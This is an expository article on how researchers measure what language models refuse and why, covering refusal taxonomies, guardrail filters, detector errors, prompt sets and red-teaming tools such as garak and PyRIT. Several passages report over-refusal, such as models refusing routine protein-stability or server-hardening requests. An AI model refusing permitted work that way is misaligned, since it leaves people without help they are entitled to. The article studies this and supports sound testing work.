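# Tools for finding what a language model refuses and what triggers the refusal

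## What a refusal is and where a model's constraints sit

A refusal is a response in which a language model, or a filter around it, declines all or part of a request. Chat assistants refuse to help build weapons or find a stranger's address, but they also refuse many harmless requests. Their developers publish general policies but rarely a full list of what their models refuse, so outsiders, and often the developers themselves, have to test the models to find out. The tools for doing this range from a file of prompts and a short script to programs that read a model's internal activations while it processes a request.

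*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models in May 2026, five times each. A third of the prompts concerned human proteins with no known biosecurity risk, and three of these asked for a protein to be made more stable, a routine task in protein engineering. All four Claude models tested, made by Anthropic, refused those three every time. Across all the harmless prompts, refusal rates ranged from zero for Amazon's Nova Pro to 91.5% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6.

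One such pair of responses shows that two products differ on one request, but it doesn't reveal whether the Claude model declined or a filter stopped the request first, which words mattered, or what else the same system would reject.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words and word fragments. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training on a huge body of text makes a model good at continuing documents. A second stage, post-training, turns it into an assistant that answers requests. In instruction fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses to the same request, and further training makes the kind they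 prefer more probable. If they prefer a refusal to a bomb recipe, the model becomes more likely to refuse.

This procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes, until the model is likely to refuse requests like those in the examples. It doesn't write a list of forbidden topics into the model, and nobody specifies which requests count as similar to the examples.

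Outsiders cannot get the list from the training data either. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies keep most of that data private and that the rules they had disclosed by then were loose. Some projects let human raters define harm implicitly, by choosing the less harmful of two responses. Others asked an AI system to judge whether a text was "toxic" or "dangerous" without defining those words exactly. The 2024 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models had six rules and a handful of examples. Public datasets do not fill the gap. None of the refusals that von Recum and colleagues collected from them concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

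A developer has the training examples but cannot tell from them how far the model will generalise, and the results can be odd. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, analysed 2,390 interactions from a college competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender, yet 12.2% were refused outright. The refusal rate was 43.8% for requests about hardening a system against attack and zero for requests about reading logs. Refusal was 2.72 times likelier when the prompt contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", even when the students said they were defending. These are correlations, and some tasks may involve such words but lead to refusals for other reasons. Still, it is unlikely that any developer intended to stop students from securing a server.

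### An early attempt at prediction

If refusals follow patterns in the wording of prompts, a second program might learn to predict them. Reuter and Schulze (2023), two researchers at Michigan State University, tried this within months of ChatGPT's release. In *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, they labelled by hand ChatGPT's responses to 1,706 prompts, most of them questions from Quora or requests for poems about American political figures. A small change to a prompt could trigger a refusal. For example, ChatGPT told a joke about men but declined to tell one about women. It also refused to answer a sincere question about how destructive a bomb made from all the world's uranium would be.

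The two researchers had expected a clean split between refusing and complying, but found a continuum. Of the 646 responses they counted as refusals, only 346 rejected the request outright. Another 215 answered a related but more acceptable question, 61 contradicted an assumption in the prompt, 21 disavowed the answer they went on to give, and three urged the user to consider ethics or safety. Correcting a false premise could arguably count as an answer, and reclassifying those 61 responses would lower the refusal rate without any change in the model.

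Reuter and Schulze then trained two classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories. The first read a response and decided whether it was a refusal; its best version was right 96.5% of the time. They used it to label the responses to 10,000 more Quora questions, then trained the second classifier on this data to predict a refusal from the question alone. The second classifier was right on 75.9% of the hand-labelled Quora questions, a modest improvement on the roughly 69% that always guessing "answered" would have scored, going by the compliance rates in the paper.

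The more durable result is the list of words that pushed a simpler version of the predictor towards "refused": "trump", plural names of groups such as "girls", "indians" and "muslims", and "stupid". The phrase "what are" pushed the other way. The study could not establish whether a controversial name itself set off refusals or merely appeared in questions that ChatGPT would have refused anyway. A refusal trigger is a word, topic, phrasing or context whose presence makes refusal more likely. Separating real triggers from words that merely appear in prompts the model would refuse anyway requires controlled changes to the prompt.

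### Kinds of refusal

Many of ChatGPT's refusals in 2023 were on principle, but a model can also refuse a request for other reasons. Von Recum and colleagues sort refusals into 16 categories in two groups, "should not" and "cannot". In a "should not" refusal, a rule forbids the task. The rule may be a law, a privacy protection, a ban on sexual content, a limit on spreading dangerous knowledge, or an instruction from the company whose product the user is talking to. In a "cannot" refusal, the model is unable to do the task, for example because a text-only model was asked to draw a picture or because the user forgot to paste in the program they wanted repaired.

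*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser scheme with four categories: safety and policy, capability limits, missing information, and over-refusal. It puts requests that treat the model as a person, such as asking what it had for breakfast, under capability limits. These requests should have their own category, because a model that declines them doesn't lack a skill.

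Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. Unlike the other categories, it depends on the tester's judgment of the request rather than the model's reason for refusing. In the protein study, a request counted as harmless if it involved a human protein with no biosecurity flags in a public database. A tester with a stricter standard would count fewer of the same responses as over-refusals.

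The reason for a refusal is often hard to tell from the response. "I can't" may mean that the model is unable to do something or that a rule forbids it, and older models in particular tended to explain no further. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, includes 144 unexplained refusals from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and 72% of them read "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Newer models vary their wording and give more reasons. When four annotators independently classified 501 refusals for von Recum and colleagues, all four agreed on a category in only 27% of cases. The sample deliberately favoured unusual refusals, but the researchers also attribute the low agreement to responses that gave no clear reason, which left the annotators to guess it from the request.

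Some constraints produce no refusal. In soft censorship, the model answers but leaves out or distorts what it could have said, as in a politician's biography that omits a scandal. The line between this and a partial answer is not sharp. In the protein study, 15.8% of all responses addressed the task but omitted something substantial, with an explicit hedge or caveat. A biography with an unmarked omission gives readers no such warning, and a count of refusals records it as an answer.

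### Where a constraint can sit

Post-training may put the constraint in the model's weights. The model then generates the refusal the user sees, and every copy of the model has the same tendency to refuse, no matter who runs it.

A constraint may also be in the system prompt, which is a set of instructions that a company places before the conversation and that users usually cannot see. For example, a shop may instruct its assistant to discuss only the shop's products. The model writes these refusals too, so a user can seldom tell them from trained ones by the response alone. Changing the system prompt can have a large effect on refusal rates. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts on five models, using 36 of their test prompts. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three.

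A guardrail is a separate filter or classifier that checks what goes into or comes out of the model. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, measured how many refusals come from such filters. In August 2026 he sent 7,664 prompts from public test sets to six models and used the returned stop reasons and error codes to distinguish filter blocks from the model's own refusals. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the provider's classifier stopped 794 prompts and the model itself refused 790. On one set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the classifier caused nearly three quarters of the refusals that would otherwise have been counted as the model's over-refusal. The other systems were built differently and had fewer such blocks, with 146 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 38 and 19 for two Google Gemini models, and none for two smaller models.

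People using a chat window may see a notice instead of an error code. In July 2026, some users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 saw one and posted screenshots of their blocked questions about mitochondria and cancer research. According to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026), the notice described the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now". The screenshots are not enough to tell how common the blocks were. NDTV Profit also reports that Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos, a version for which Anthropic lifts some safeguards. If so, when Fable 5 blocks a question that Mythos reliably answers, the block comes from something outside the weights.

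Finally, whoever runs the model chooses its hosting settings. One host may add a content filter that another leaves off, so the same prompt may get an empty response or a generic error from the first and an answer from the second. Weidener and colleagues therefore treat their results as measurements of an access path, meaning the model together with everything the provider wraps around it. They point out that 99.8% of the Claude refusals carried the same reason label, "safety policy", as one would expect from a filter with a few stock messages. The study's rules may have produced some of that uniformity, because they gave some filtered responses that label without any judge reading them. Weidener and colleagues are still right to be cautious about what they measured. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 23 of the 141 prompts went from mostly answered to mostly refused and none went the other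 way, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell from those figures whether the weights or the filter changed.

### Levels of access

How much a tester can find out depends on what the provider exposes. Black-box access means seeing only inputs and outputs, while white-box access includes the model's weights and internal computations. In practice, there are also levels of access between the two.

| Access | What the tester can do | What this allows |
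|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send requests and read responses | Fixed sets of prompts, automated searches for refused topics, asking the model what it would refuse, rewording a request to find a trigger |
| Prefilling | Write the first words of the response and let the model continue | Some methods of refusal discovery, the task of finding everything a model refuses without a list given in advance |
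| Token probabilities | See how probable the model makes each next token | Measuring how close a request comes to a refusal, even when the response is an answer |
| Weights | Run the model and inspect or alter its computations | Reading the refusal decision from inside, and testing the model without a provider's guardrail |

Token probabilities matter because most systems pick tokens partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Jordan took the harmless prompts that each model had refused once and gave each prompt to that model four more times. Depending on the model, 1.9% to 15.0% of the prompts with clear enough labels drew at least one refusal and at least one answer. He warns that these shares depend heavily on how disputed labels are treated. Such prompts lie on the refusal boundary, the region where small changes decide between an answer and a refusal.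 A tester who sees only text has to repeat a request many times to locate this boundary. If the provider reveals token probabilities, one query shows how likely the response is to open with an apology.

A tester who has a model's weights can inspect its internal computation. The model passes each token through a stack of layers, and its state at a given layer and token is a long vector of numbers called an activation. Joad and colleagues, for example, read the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with public weights, at layer 20 and at a token just before the response begins. They compare activations for requests that call for a refusal with those for harmless requests to find a direction in activation space that separates the two groups, called a refusal direction.

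Many recent models also write a chain of thought, which is working text that comes before the final answer. Where the provider shows it, a tester may find passages about whether a policy applies or whether the user's stated purpose is believable. But the same model generates this text, and it may leave out what actually caused the decision. If a guardrail stops the request before the model starts, there is no chain of thought to read. White-box methods can't detect a filter that runs on the provider's servers either, even if the tester has the model's weights and examines every layer.

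## Deciding whether a response is a refusal

Every method of testing a model for refusals depends on labelling its responses as refusals or answers. People can label a few hundred responses by hand, but some collections are too large for that. SpeechMap, an open project that tests whether models will write contentious speech on request, has 569,000 responses from 269 models. Testers therefore leave most of the labelling to an automatic detector. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing the safety of chatbots and similar applications, lists three common kinds: a search for stock phrases, a classifier trained to recognise refusals, and a general-purpose language model instructed to judge the responses.

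### Stock phrases

A phrase detector searches a response for phrases from a fixed list and labels the response a refusal if it finds one. The list in *Steering the CensorShip* (2025), a study of censorship in language models, includes outright refusals ("I cannot", "I apologize"), appeals to a rule ("is a serious crime", "goes against my"), and corrections of the user ("It is impossible"). A longer list catches more refusals but raises more false alarms, because an ordinary explanation of burglary law may well contain "is a serious crime".

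Searching for "sorry" can also mislabel an answer as a refusal. *sudoLLM* (2025), a study of models that treat users differently according to their role, gives the example of a medical answer that opens by saying sorry for the user's discomfort and then gives advice. The study's models were told to refuse in one fixed wording but still produced many variants, any of which a fixed list of phrases might miss.

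A keyword search can miss refusals because of a small difference in punctuation. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) searched for "can't" with a straight apostrophe, but Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, sometimes used a curly one. Fixing this raised the number of refusals found in one of the paper's two datasets from 71 to 91. All 20 missed refusals were responses to prompts about North Koreans. Without them, the model appeared to refuse prompts about North Koreans 1.15 times as often as prompts about Americans, but the corrected ratio was 1.76.

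The position of the phrase is a useful clue. When Kashif and colleagues checked the matches in their other dataset by hand, all 54 at the very start of a response were real refusals, but four of the 13 that came later were in substantive answers.

Despite these errors, phrase matching is cheap and gives the same result every time, while a commercial judge model's results may vary. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), a comparison of post-training methods, uses phrase matching to count over-refusals on XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts containing unsafe requests and harmless ones that look similar. The paper cites an earlier study in which phrase matching came close to the judgments of three human annotators on the same prompts. The method is weakest on base models, which have not had instruction training and don't reliably use the stock phrases.

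### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier is usually a small language model that has learned from labelled examples of refusals and answers. It takes the response, often together with the prompt, and returns a label. WildGuard, an open moderation model from 2024, takes both, and one of the labels it returns is whether the response is a refusal.

Joad and colleagues tested WildGuard before using it in their study of refusal directions. Three of them independently labelled a model's responses to the 450 XSTest prompts, and all three agreed on 401. On those 401, WildGuard matched the human label 96.3% of the time and phrase matching 90.0%. On the full set, WildGuard matched the majority label 89.5% of the time. The 89.5% is more comparable to the agreement between pairs of annotators, which ranged from 89.7% to 95.3%, because the 96.3% excludes the 49 responses the annotators disagreed on.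 Many of the difficult responses asked for clarification, or stated a limitation and then offered some help.

A classifier trained to detect harm is poorly suited to detecting refusals. Meta's Llama Guard 3 sorts text into safe and unsafe, and both a polite refusal of a harmless question and a good answer to it are safe. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* used Llama Guard 3 to measure over-refusal in versions of Google's Gemma, and the classifier usually found fewer over-refusals than phrase matching did. The exception was the base model, where the classifier found 3.2% and phrase matching found 0.4%.

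Classifiers also make mistakes on responses unlike their training examples. *Measuring What Matters* names two open classifiers, from LibrAI and ProtectAI, but warns that an application with its own style of refusal may need a specially trained detector. SpeechMap tried small classifiers and rejected them because they often could not tell whether a model had really done what the user asked.

Some researchers combine a classifier with a language-model judge. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a study of making models refuse selectively, first runs every response through a small classifier. If the classifier detects a refusal, that label is final, and a language model judges only the remaining responses. This catches refusals that the classifier missed, but it doesn't correct answers that the classifier wrongly labeled as refusals.

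### Language-model judges

A language-model judge receives the response, usually the prompt as well, and written instructions on what counts as a refusal. It returns a label and sometimes a reason. This lets the tester define refusal in ordinary language and adapt the definition to the task. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), for example, had models edit people's online posts. Some posts moralised or argued against engaging with someone, so a correctly edited post could sound like a refusal. The researchers therefore told the judge to ignore what the post said. They asked the judge twice about each response and counted a refusal if either verdict was "yes", which misses fewer refusals but produces more false alarms.

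Some judges also block the material they are supposed to assess, as *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found in early trials of candidate judges. When SpeechMap chose a new judge, it required one that did not do this.

SpeechMap's change of judge shows how much scores depend on this choice. Its original judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, sorted responses into complete, evasive and denial. SpeechMap replaced it with xAI's Grok-4.1-fast, mainly to save money, and the average cost of judging one model fell from $9.91 to $0.66. In preliminary tests on a sample of GPT-4o's labels, most candidate replacements agreed with GPT-4o on slightly under 80% of responses. SpeechMap reviewed 60 responses on which the candidates broadly disagreed with GPT-4o, and revised the reference labels. SpeechMap acknowledges that this made every candidate look more accurate, because the revisions moved the labels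 towards the candidates' consensus.

SpeechMap then relabeled all the old responses with the new judge. About 31,000 labels changed, roughly 5% of the total, but the overall share of complete answers fell only from 63.76% to 63.62%. Nearly all the changes were into or out of the evasive category, and only 849 responses switched directly between complete and denial.

The changes did not cancel out for every model. The share of complete answers rose by 10.6 percentage points for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, but fell by 8.0 points for Google's Gemma 3 27B and from 34.9% to 29.0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average for all of Anthropic's models dropped by 3.6 points. The models themselves had not changed. SpeechMap considers the shifts minor for following trends over time, which is reasonable for the overall average, but the judge alone could account for a five-point gap between two models.

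### How small errors distort a low refusal rate

A judge that is right 95% of the time can greatly overstate how often a model refuses if refusals are rare. Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses, of which 20 are refusals, a true rate of 2%. The judge catches 95% of the refusals, which is 19, but it also labels 5% of the 980 answers as refusals, which is 49. It therefore reports 68 refusals, a measured rate of 6.8%.

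Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general relation. Sensitivity is the share of true refusals that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of answers that it correctly labels as answers. Applied to refusals, their formula is:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

If a model refuses 2% of the time and the judge mislabels 5% of refusals and 5% of non-refusals, the measured refusal rate is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.068, or 6.8%. With these error rates, the judge overstates every true rate below 50% and understates every one above it, so a true rate of 90% is measured as 86%. The errors also distort comparisons between models. A second model that refuses 4% of the time has a measured rate of 8.6%, which is only about a quarter higher than the first model's, although its true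 rate is twice as high.

The relation can be turned round to correct the result:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the correction gives 0.018 / 0.90, or 2%. To use it, the tester needs to estimate the judge's error rates by labelling a sample of responses by hand and comparing those labels with the judge's. For a model that rarely refuses, most of that sample should be answers, because mislabelled answers cause most of the error. But if the tester estimates the specificity from 200 hand-labelled answers, the formula of Lee and colleagues gives a margin of more than three percentage points on either side of the corrected 2%, no matter how many responses the judge labels, so the true rate could be zero.

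*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is with a weak judge. If a judge catches 60% of refusals and mislabels 30% of answers as refusals, the denominator is 0.3, and an error of one point in the measured rate becomes more than three points in the corrected one. The same study notes that reusing one hand-labelled sample for several models assumes that the judge makes the same errors on all of them. SpeechMap's results cast doubt on that assumption, since the gap between its two judges varied so much from model to model.

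### Partial answers

Much of the disagreement between detectors comes from responses that are neither a clear refusal nor a full answer. SpeechMap found some responses in which a model refused outright and then gave the user exactly what they had requested. A phrase detector labels these as refusals, while a judge's label depends on its instructions.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to label 7,376 responses in its main experiment as comply, refuse or ambiguous, after the researchers had audited the model's reasons on a pilot set of 100. Under the paper's written rules for borderline responses, a response counts as a refusal if it deflects with phrases such as "it's important to note" and provides no substance, or if it stays on the topic of a harmful request but leaves out the actionable details. A request for clarification counts as ambiguous when the prompt is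 harmless but unclear.

The rule on omitted details is the most debatable. Someone who asks how a poison works may get an explanation of its effects on the body without a recipe. For many such requests, this safe partial answer is the best response. It is fair to call it a refusal because the model declined part of the request, but a yes-or-no count then doesn't distinguish it from "I can't help with that". A lenient rule counts even a response with almost no content as an answer. The choice between strict and lenient rules can also change how well a model appears to predict its own refusals.

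A third label avoids some of this. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) uses refuse, partial and comply, where partial means limited information with caveats or warnings. Kashif and colleagues recommend a separate category for responses that open with a disclaimer and then answer. In one of their datasets, 28 of the 160 answers about Americans opened by mentioning that the writer was an AI, compared with 8 of the 137 about North Koreans. Outright refusals showed the opposite pattern, and counting the disclaimers as refusals would have hidden part of it.

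Other judges use a much wider definition. *Refusal Steering* (2025), which studies Chinese models' responses on political topics, gives its judge twelve categories of refusal that cover behaviour such as changing the subject, omitting information and substituting a state-approved account. A refusal rate that includes the last two, which are forms of soft censorship, is not comparable with one from a phrase list.

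A model that doesn't refuse may still fail to help the user. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) asked 32 models to design toxic proteins and ran the sequences through software that predicts whether a protein is plausible and toxic. Ten models never refused, but the share of each model's outputs that passed all the checks ranged from zero to 24.4%, largely because some models were bad at the task.

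### Repeated sampling

Even a perfect judge would give an unreliable result if the tester asked each question only once. Larsen put 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each. He varied the random seed and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs. Labels were by far the least stable for requests that appeared to concern copyrighted text and hardly varied for requests about self-harm.

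For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single response matched the majority label from all 20 runs 92.5% of the time. At a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable token, one response was nearly always enough. Larsen recommends three responses at low temperatures and ten when a test mixes temperatures.

Some of this instability comes from the judge. Larsen had two judges label the same responses from two of the models, and they agreed on 89.1%. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.62, well below the 0.93 that Joad and colleagues report for WildGuard on their easier subset. For Llama 3.1 8B, labels changed on 32% of prompts with one judge and 27.3% with the other. Repeating the request therefore helps with randomness in the model but does not correct a judge that consistently mislabels a certain kind of response.

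In models that write a chain of thought, the reasoning is another source of variation. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four models and found that outcomes varied much less in all of them once the chain of thought was fixed. Different reasoning on the same prompt can lead to a different decision, so a tester who repeats a request should let the model generate new reasoning each time.

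### Languages the detector was not trained on

Most phrase lists are in English, and a classifier may have been trained on few or no examples in the language of the response. Azime and colleagues built a dataset of safe and unsafe prompts, with responses, in English and ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. They trained a refusal detector on this dataset and compared it with an older multilingual detector that did not cover African languages and accepted only short inputs. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged responses that are refusals with the share of refusals that get flagged. The new detector scored over 90 out of 100 on both English and African-language data, and the older one scored under 70.

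The gain is large, but all the responses in the dataset came from xAI's Grok 3, which was instructed to refuse unsafe prompts clearly and explain why. Vaguer refusals from other models may be harder to detect.

Azime and colleagues also describe "incidental non-assistance", in which a model fails to help because its response is garbled, incomplete or irrelevant. Their judge scored the linguistic quality of Llama 3.1 8B's responses at 8.4 out of 100 in African languages and 74.1 for English versions of the same prompts. A detector that checks only whether the user got help can mistake an unusable response to a harmful request for safe behaviour. A tester needs to score language quality separately to avoid counting such responses as refusals.

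### Tests that discard refusals

Researchers who test a model's writing for bias often detect refusals only to remove them, because a one-line apology contains little to assess. Kashif and colleagues argue that this removes evidence of unequal treatment. They asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, in situations such as renting a room or applying for housing assistance. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused. When the prompts asked how the model would feel about a situation, it refused 43 of 60 about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. When they asked what should be done, it refused 58 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans.

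Putting the refusals back did not solve the problem. Kashif and colleagues ran them through seven bias-scoring tools: two word lists, a toxicity classifier and four language-model judges. One word list rated refusals as cleaner than answers, so the group the model refused more often now appeared to suffer less bias. The other word list registered a difference only because it contained the word "can" and split "can't" in two. The two judges that could distinguish biased from unbiased answers left most refusals unflagged.

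A better judge probably would not help, because each tool scores one response at a time, and the disparity appears only in a comparison of refusal rates between groups. The proposed remedy is to report those rates next to the scores for the answers. All the refusals in the experiment came from one small model, and prompts about North Korea may trigger caution about sanctions as well as prejudice. Neither limitation affects the argument about scoring responses one at a time.

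### Model refusals and guardrail blocks

A detector that reads only text may give the same label to a model's refusal and a filter's block notice. A tester who attributes filter blocks like those Jordan counted to the model will draw the wrong conclusions about its training, and a developer who wants fewer over-refusals may retrain the model when the filter is at fault.

Some providers now document signals that help identify refusals. *Stop reasons and fallback*, in Anthropic's developer guide, describes a field in every response that gives the reason the text ended. The value "end_turn" means the model finished naturally, which would normally include a refusal in the model's own words. According to *Handle streaming refusals*, also from Anthropic, models from Claude 4 onwards return "refusal" when a classifier intervenes during a streamed response. A further field gives a category and an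 explanation.

Testers have to check for these fields. Anthropic sends such a refusal with HTTP status 200, the standard code for a successful request, so a script that checks only for errors will miss it. Developers can also have refused requests passed automatically to another model. If this option is on, the answer may come from a model other than the one under test, so the script should record which model replied.

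A company that builds a product on someone else's model can add its own filter and show users only a polite sentence when the filter blocks something. In *Behind the Refusal*, Hackett and Garraghan (2026) distinguished these guardrail blocks from model refusals using only black-box access, with an average F1 score of 98% on previously unseen prompts.

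## Testing with fixed sets of prompts

Testers usually find out what a model refuses by writing a list of requests, sending them all to the model and counting the refusals. Because the list stays the same, they can compare two models or two versions of the same model. But the result depends heavily on what the list contains.

Two recent biology tests had different results for Anthropic's models. In the protein study of May 2026, four Claude models refused some routine requests every time. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tests how well models reason about laboratory procedures, made 1,490 attempts with each of nine models, and Claude Opus 5 refused none. Only Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash refused any, 106 in all. The results may differ because Anthropic changed something in Opus 5, which came out after May, or because the requests were different, but these two tests can't show which.

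### How a prompt set is built

Most prompt sets start from a taxonomy, a list of the topics or kinds of request to cover. SORRY-Bench, a test published in 2024, divides unsafe requests into 44 categories, from insults to medical advice, with ten basic requests in each. The equal numbers keep a few popular topics from dominating the average. SORRY-Bench also rewords the requests in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings and other languages, because a model may refuse one wording and answer another.

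Ten requests per category are enough to estimate a model's average refusal rate over 44 categories, but too few to estimate its rate in any one of them. If a model would refuse a quarter of what people might ask in a category, the chance that it answers all ten test requests is 0.75 to the tenth power, or about 6%, so a score of zero doesn't rule out a refusal rate that users would notice. This calculation also assumes that the ten requests are a random sample of what people ask, but the authors chose them.

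CoCoNot, another test from 2024, covers more than safety. Its five categories are incomplete requests, requests beyond the model's abilities, questions with no determinate answer, requests that treat the model as a person, and unsafe requests. It can therefore detect a model that handles requests about weapons carefully but makes up a summary when the user has forgotten to attach the document.

If a set contains only unsafe requests, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. *XSTest* (2023) therefore combines 250 harmless prompts with 200 unsafe ones. Many of the harmless prompts use a dangerous word innocently. One asks how to kill a Python process, meaning to stop a computer program. The unsafe prompts keep much of the wording but ask for something harmful. *XSTest* concluded that the models it tested were oversensitive to certain safety-related words and phrases, and called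 this lexical overfitting. Campbell's students, who met more refusals when they used words like "exploit", may have run into the same problem three years later.

Writing such prompts by hand is slow, so OR-Bench (2024) automated the work. A language model wrote harmful requests and turned them into harmless ones that still looked suspicious. A panel of models then removed any that seemed harmful, leaving 80,000 prompts. Because models decided which requests count as harmless, their mistakes become part of the test. OR-Bench also has a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts that several leading models had refused. This subset is good for telling models apart, but the refusal rate on it doesn't estimate how often a model refuses ordinary users.

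Matched pairs, which are two prompts that differ in one respect, are the most useful design for finding out why a model refuses. When Reuter and Schulze asked ChatGPT for jokes, it produced one about men but not one about women. If that result holds over many repetitions, the change of word must have caused the difference. Results are harder to interpret when changing a word also changes the situation. For example, replacing "Toronto" with "Beijing" in a request for help with a petition also changes the legal risk to the person asking.

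### Software for running the tests

A tester can run a prompt set with a short script or with one of several free programs. In all of these programs, a prompt source supplies the requests, a connector sends them to the target (the model under test), a detector labels the responses, and a report totals the labels. A tester can usually replace one part without changing the others, for example to try a second detector on the same prompts.

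NVIDIA's garak is a scanner for security weaknesses. It calls its prompt sources probes and pairs each with suitable detectors. After a run, it logs the responses and summarizes how often each probe succeeded in making the model misbehave. One detector looks for stock refusal phrases and reports a problem when it finds none. Someone who uses garak to measure over-refusal has to count the refusals as the problem instead, and accept the errors of phrase matching.

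Microsoft built PyRIT for red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. PyRIT can pass prompts through converters, for instance to translate them, before sending them to the target. It also stores every exchange in a database, so a tester can later relabel the same responses with a better detector.

Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a more general framework for testing models. A test in Inspect consists of a dataset, a solver that controls how the program prompts the model, and a scorer. A companion library has ready-made tests, including *XSTest*, so a tester can run an established prompt set on a new model without writing code.

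Anthropic released Petri in 2025 and built it on Inspect, but Petri doesn't use fixed prompts. The tester describes a situation in a few sentences, and a language model called the auditor holds a conversation of several turns with the target model. A judge model scores the transcript. Petri can bring out behaviour that appears only in longer conversations, but a fixed list is better for comparing refusal rates because the auditor generates its questions during the conversation, so they are never quite the same for two models.

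With all of these programs, the tester has to choose which system prompt to use, whether to leave the host's filters on, and whether to let the model reason before it answers. The tester also has to record these settings, since each can change the refusal rate.

### Following developers over time

Such settings can greatly change a model's score on SpeechMap. The project collects about 2,100 responses from each model and scores it by the share of requests it fulfils completely. At its release, xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 98.2% with reasoning on and 62.6% with it off. SpeechMap suggests that training a model to reason can alter its other behaviour, or that xAI had adjusted refusals only in reasoning mode. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored higher with reasoning on, but by less (35.8% against 29.0%).

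The system prompt also affects scores. xAI's Grok 4 Fast scored about 78%, though the company's models usually scored above 90%. After SpeechMap published this, someone from xAI asked for a retest because the company had changed the model's system prompt. The scores rose to 94.1% with reasoning and 97.9% without. SpeechMap counts this as its first major success, which it was for users who want fewer refusals. It also shows how quickly a developer can respond to a public score. Because all of SpeechMap's questions are public, a developer could adjust a model to do well on them without changing how it handles others. Nothing suggests that xAI did this, but ruling it out would require new questions.

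SpeechMap compares developers with an index. It groups the scores of all the models a developer has released by month and takes a six-month exponential moving average, which gives more recent months more weight. The index therefore partly depends on which models a developer happened to release. The low score for Grok 4.20 without reasoning lowered xAI's average enough for the French company Mistral AI to take first place. Anthropic's index was 39.3 after the change of judge.

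Some developers want their models to refuse some of these requests, so a low index doesn't mean that a developer has made a mistake. SpeechMap says that a score of 100% was never the aim. Scores near the top of the scale are too close to separate the models. Mistral 3 Large scored 98.1% and Grok 4 scored 98%, a difference of about two responses, which is well within the judge's error.

### Political figures and protest flyers

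SpeechMap tests requests for opinionated writing, but a model may also refuse to give plain information. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) studied responses to the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the name of a political figure, such as a politician, activist or diplomat. They used 2,371 names, all of people with a Wikipedia article in each of the six official UN languages, and analysed 156,486 responses from 14 models made in the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are out of date, but the method is still useful.

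Only 3.3% of the responses were refusals, which Noels and colleagues call hard censorship. They sort refusals by form, as a clue to whether a filter or the model's own training caused them. An error message suggests a filter, and so does a canned refusal, which repeats the same text in response to many different questions. They assume that all other refusals, which they call generated, come from training. A language-model judge identified these by comparing each response with the person's Wikipedia summary. Some of its labels are doubtful. For example, a Gemini model replied that there are two well-known people called Michael Collins, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut, and the judge labelled the response a refusal.

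The two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused questions about people born in Russia most often, and they refused very often in Russian. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Gemini with its default safety filters refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. It also refused far more often overall than Gemini with most filters off. The filters may not account for the whole difference, because Noels and colleagues list different versions of Gemini for the two settings.

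The study also measured soft censorship, which is harder to measure than refusal because it requires a standard for what a description should mention. Noels and colleagues based their standard on the models' own descriptions. A judge recorded whether each description presented the person as advancing or harming international norms, such as human rights, or as committing or fighting crimes such as genocide. If at least 80% of the models mentioned a point and one model left it out, the omission counted as soft censorship. By this measure, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan had a high rate of omissions for Chinese figures, although it seldom refused questions about them.

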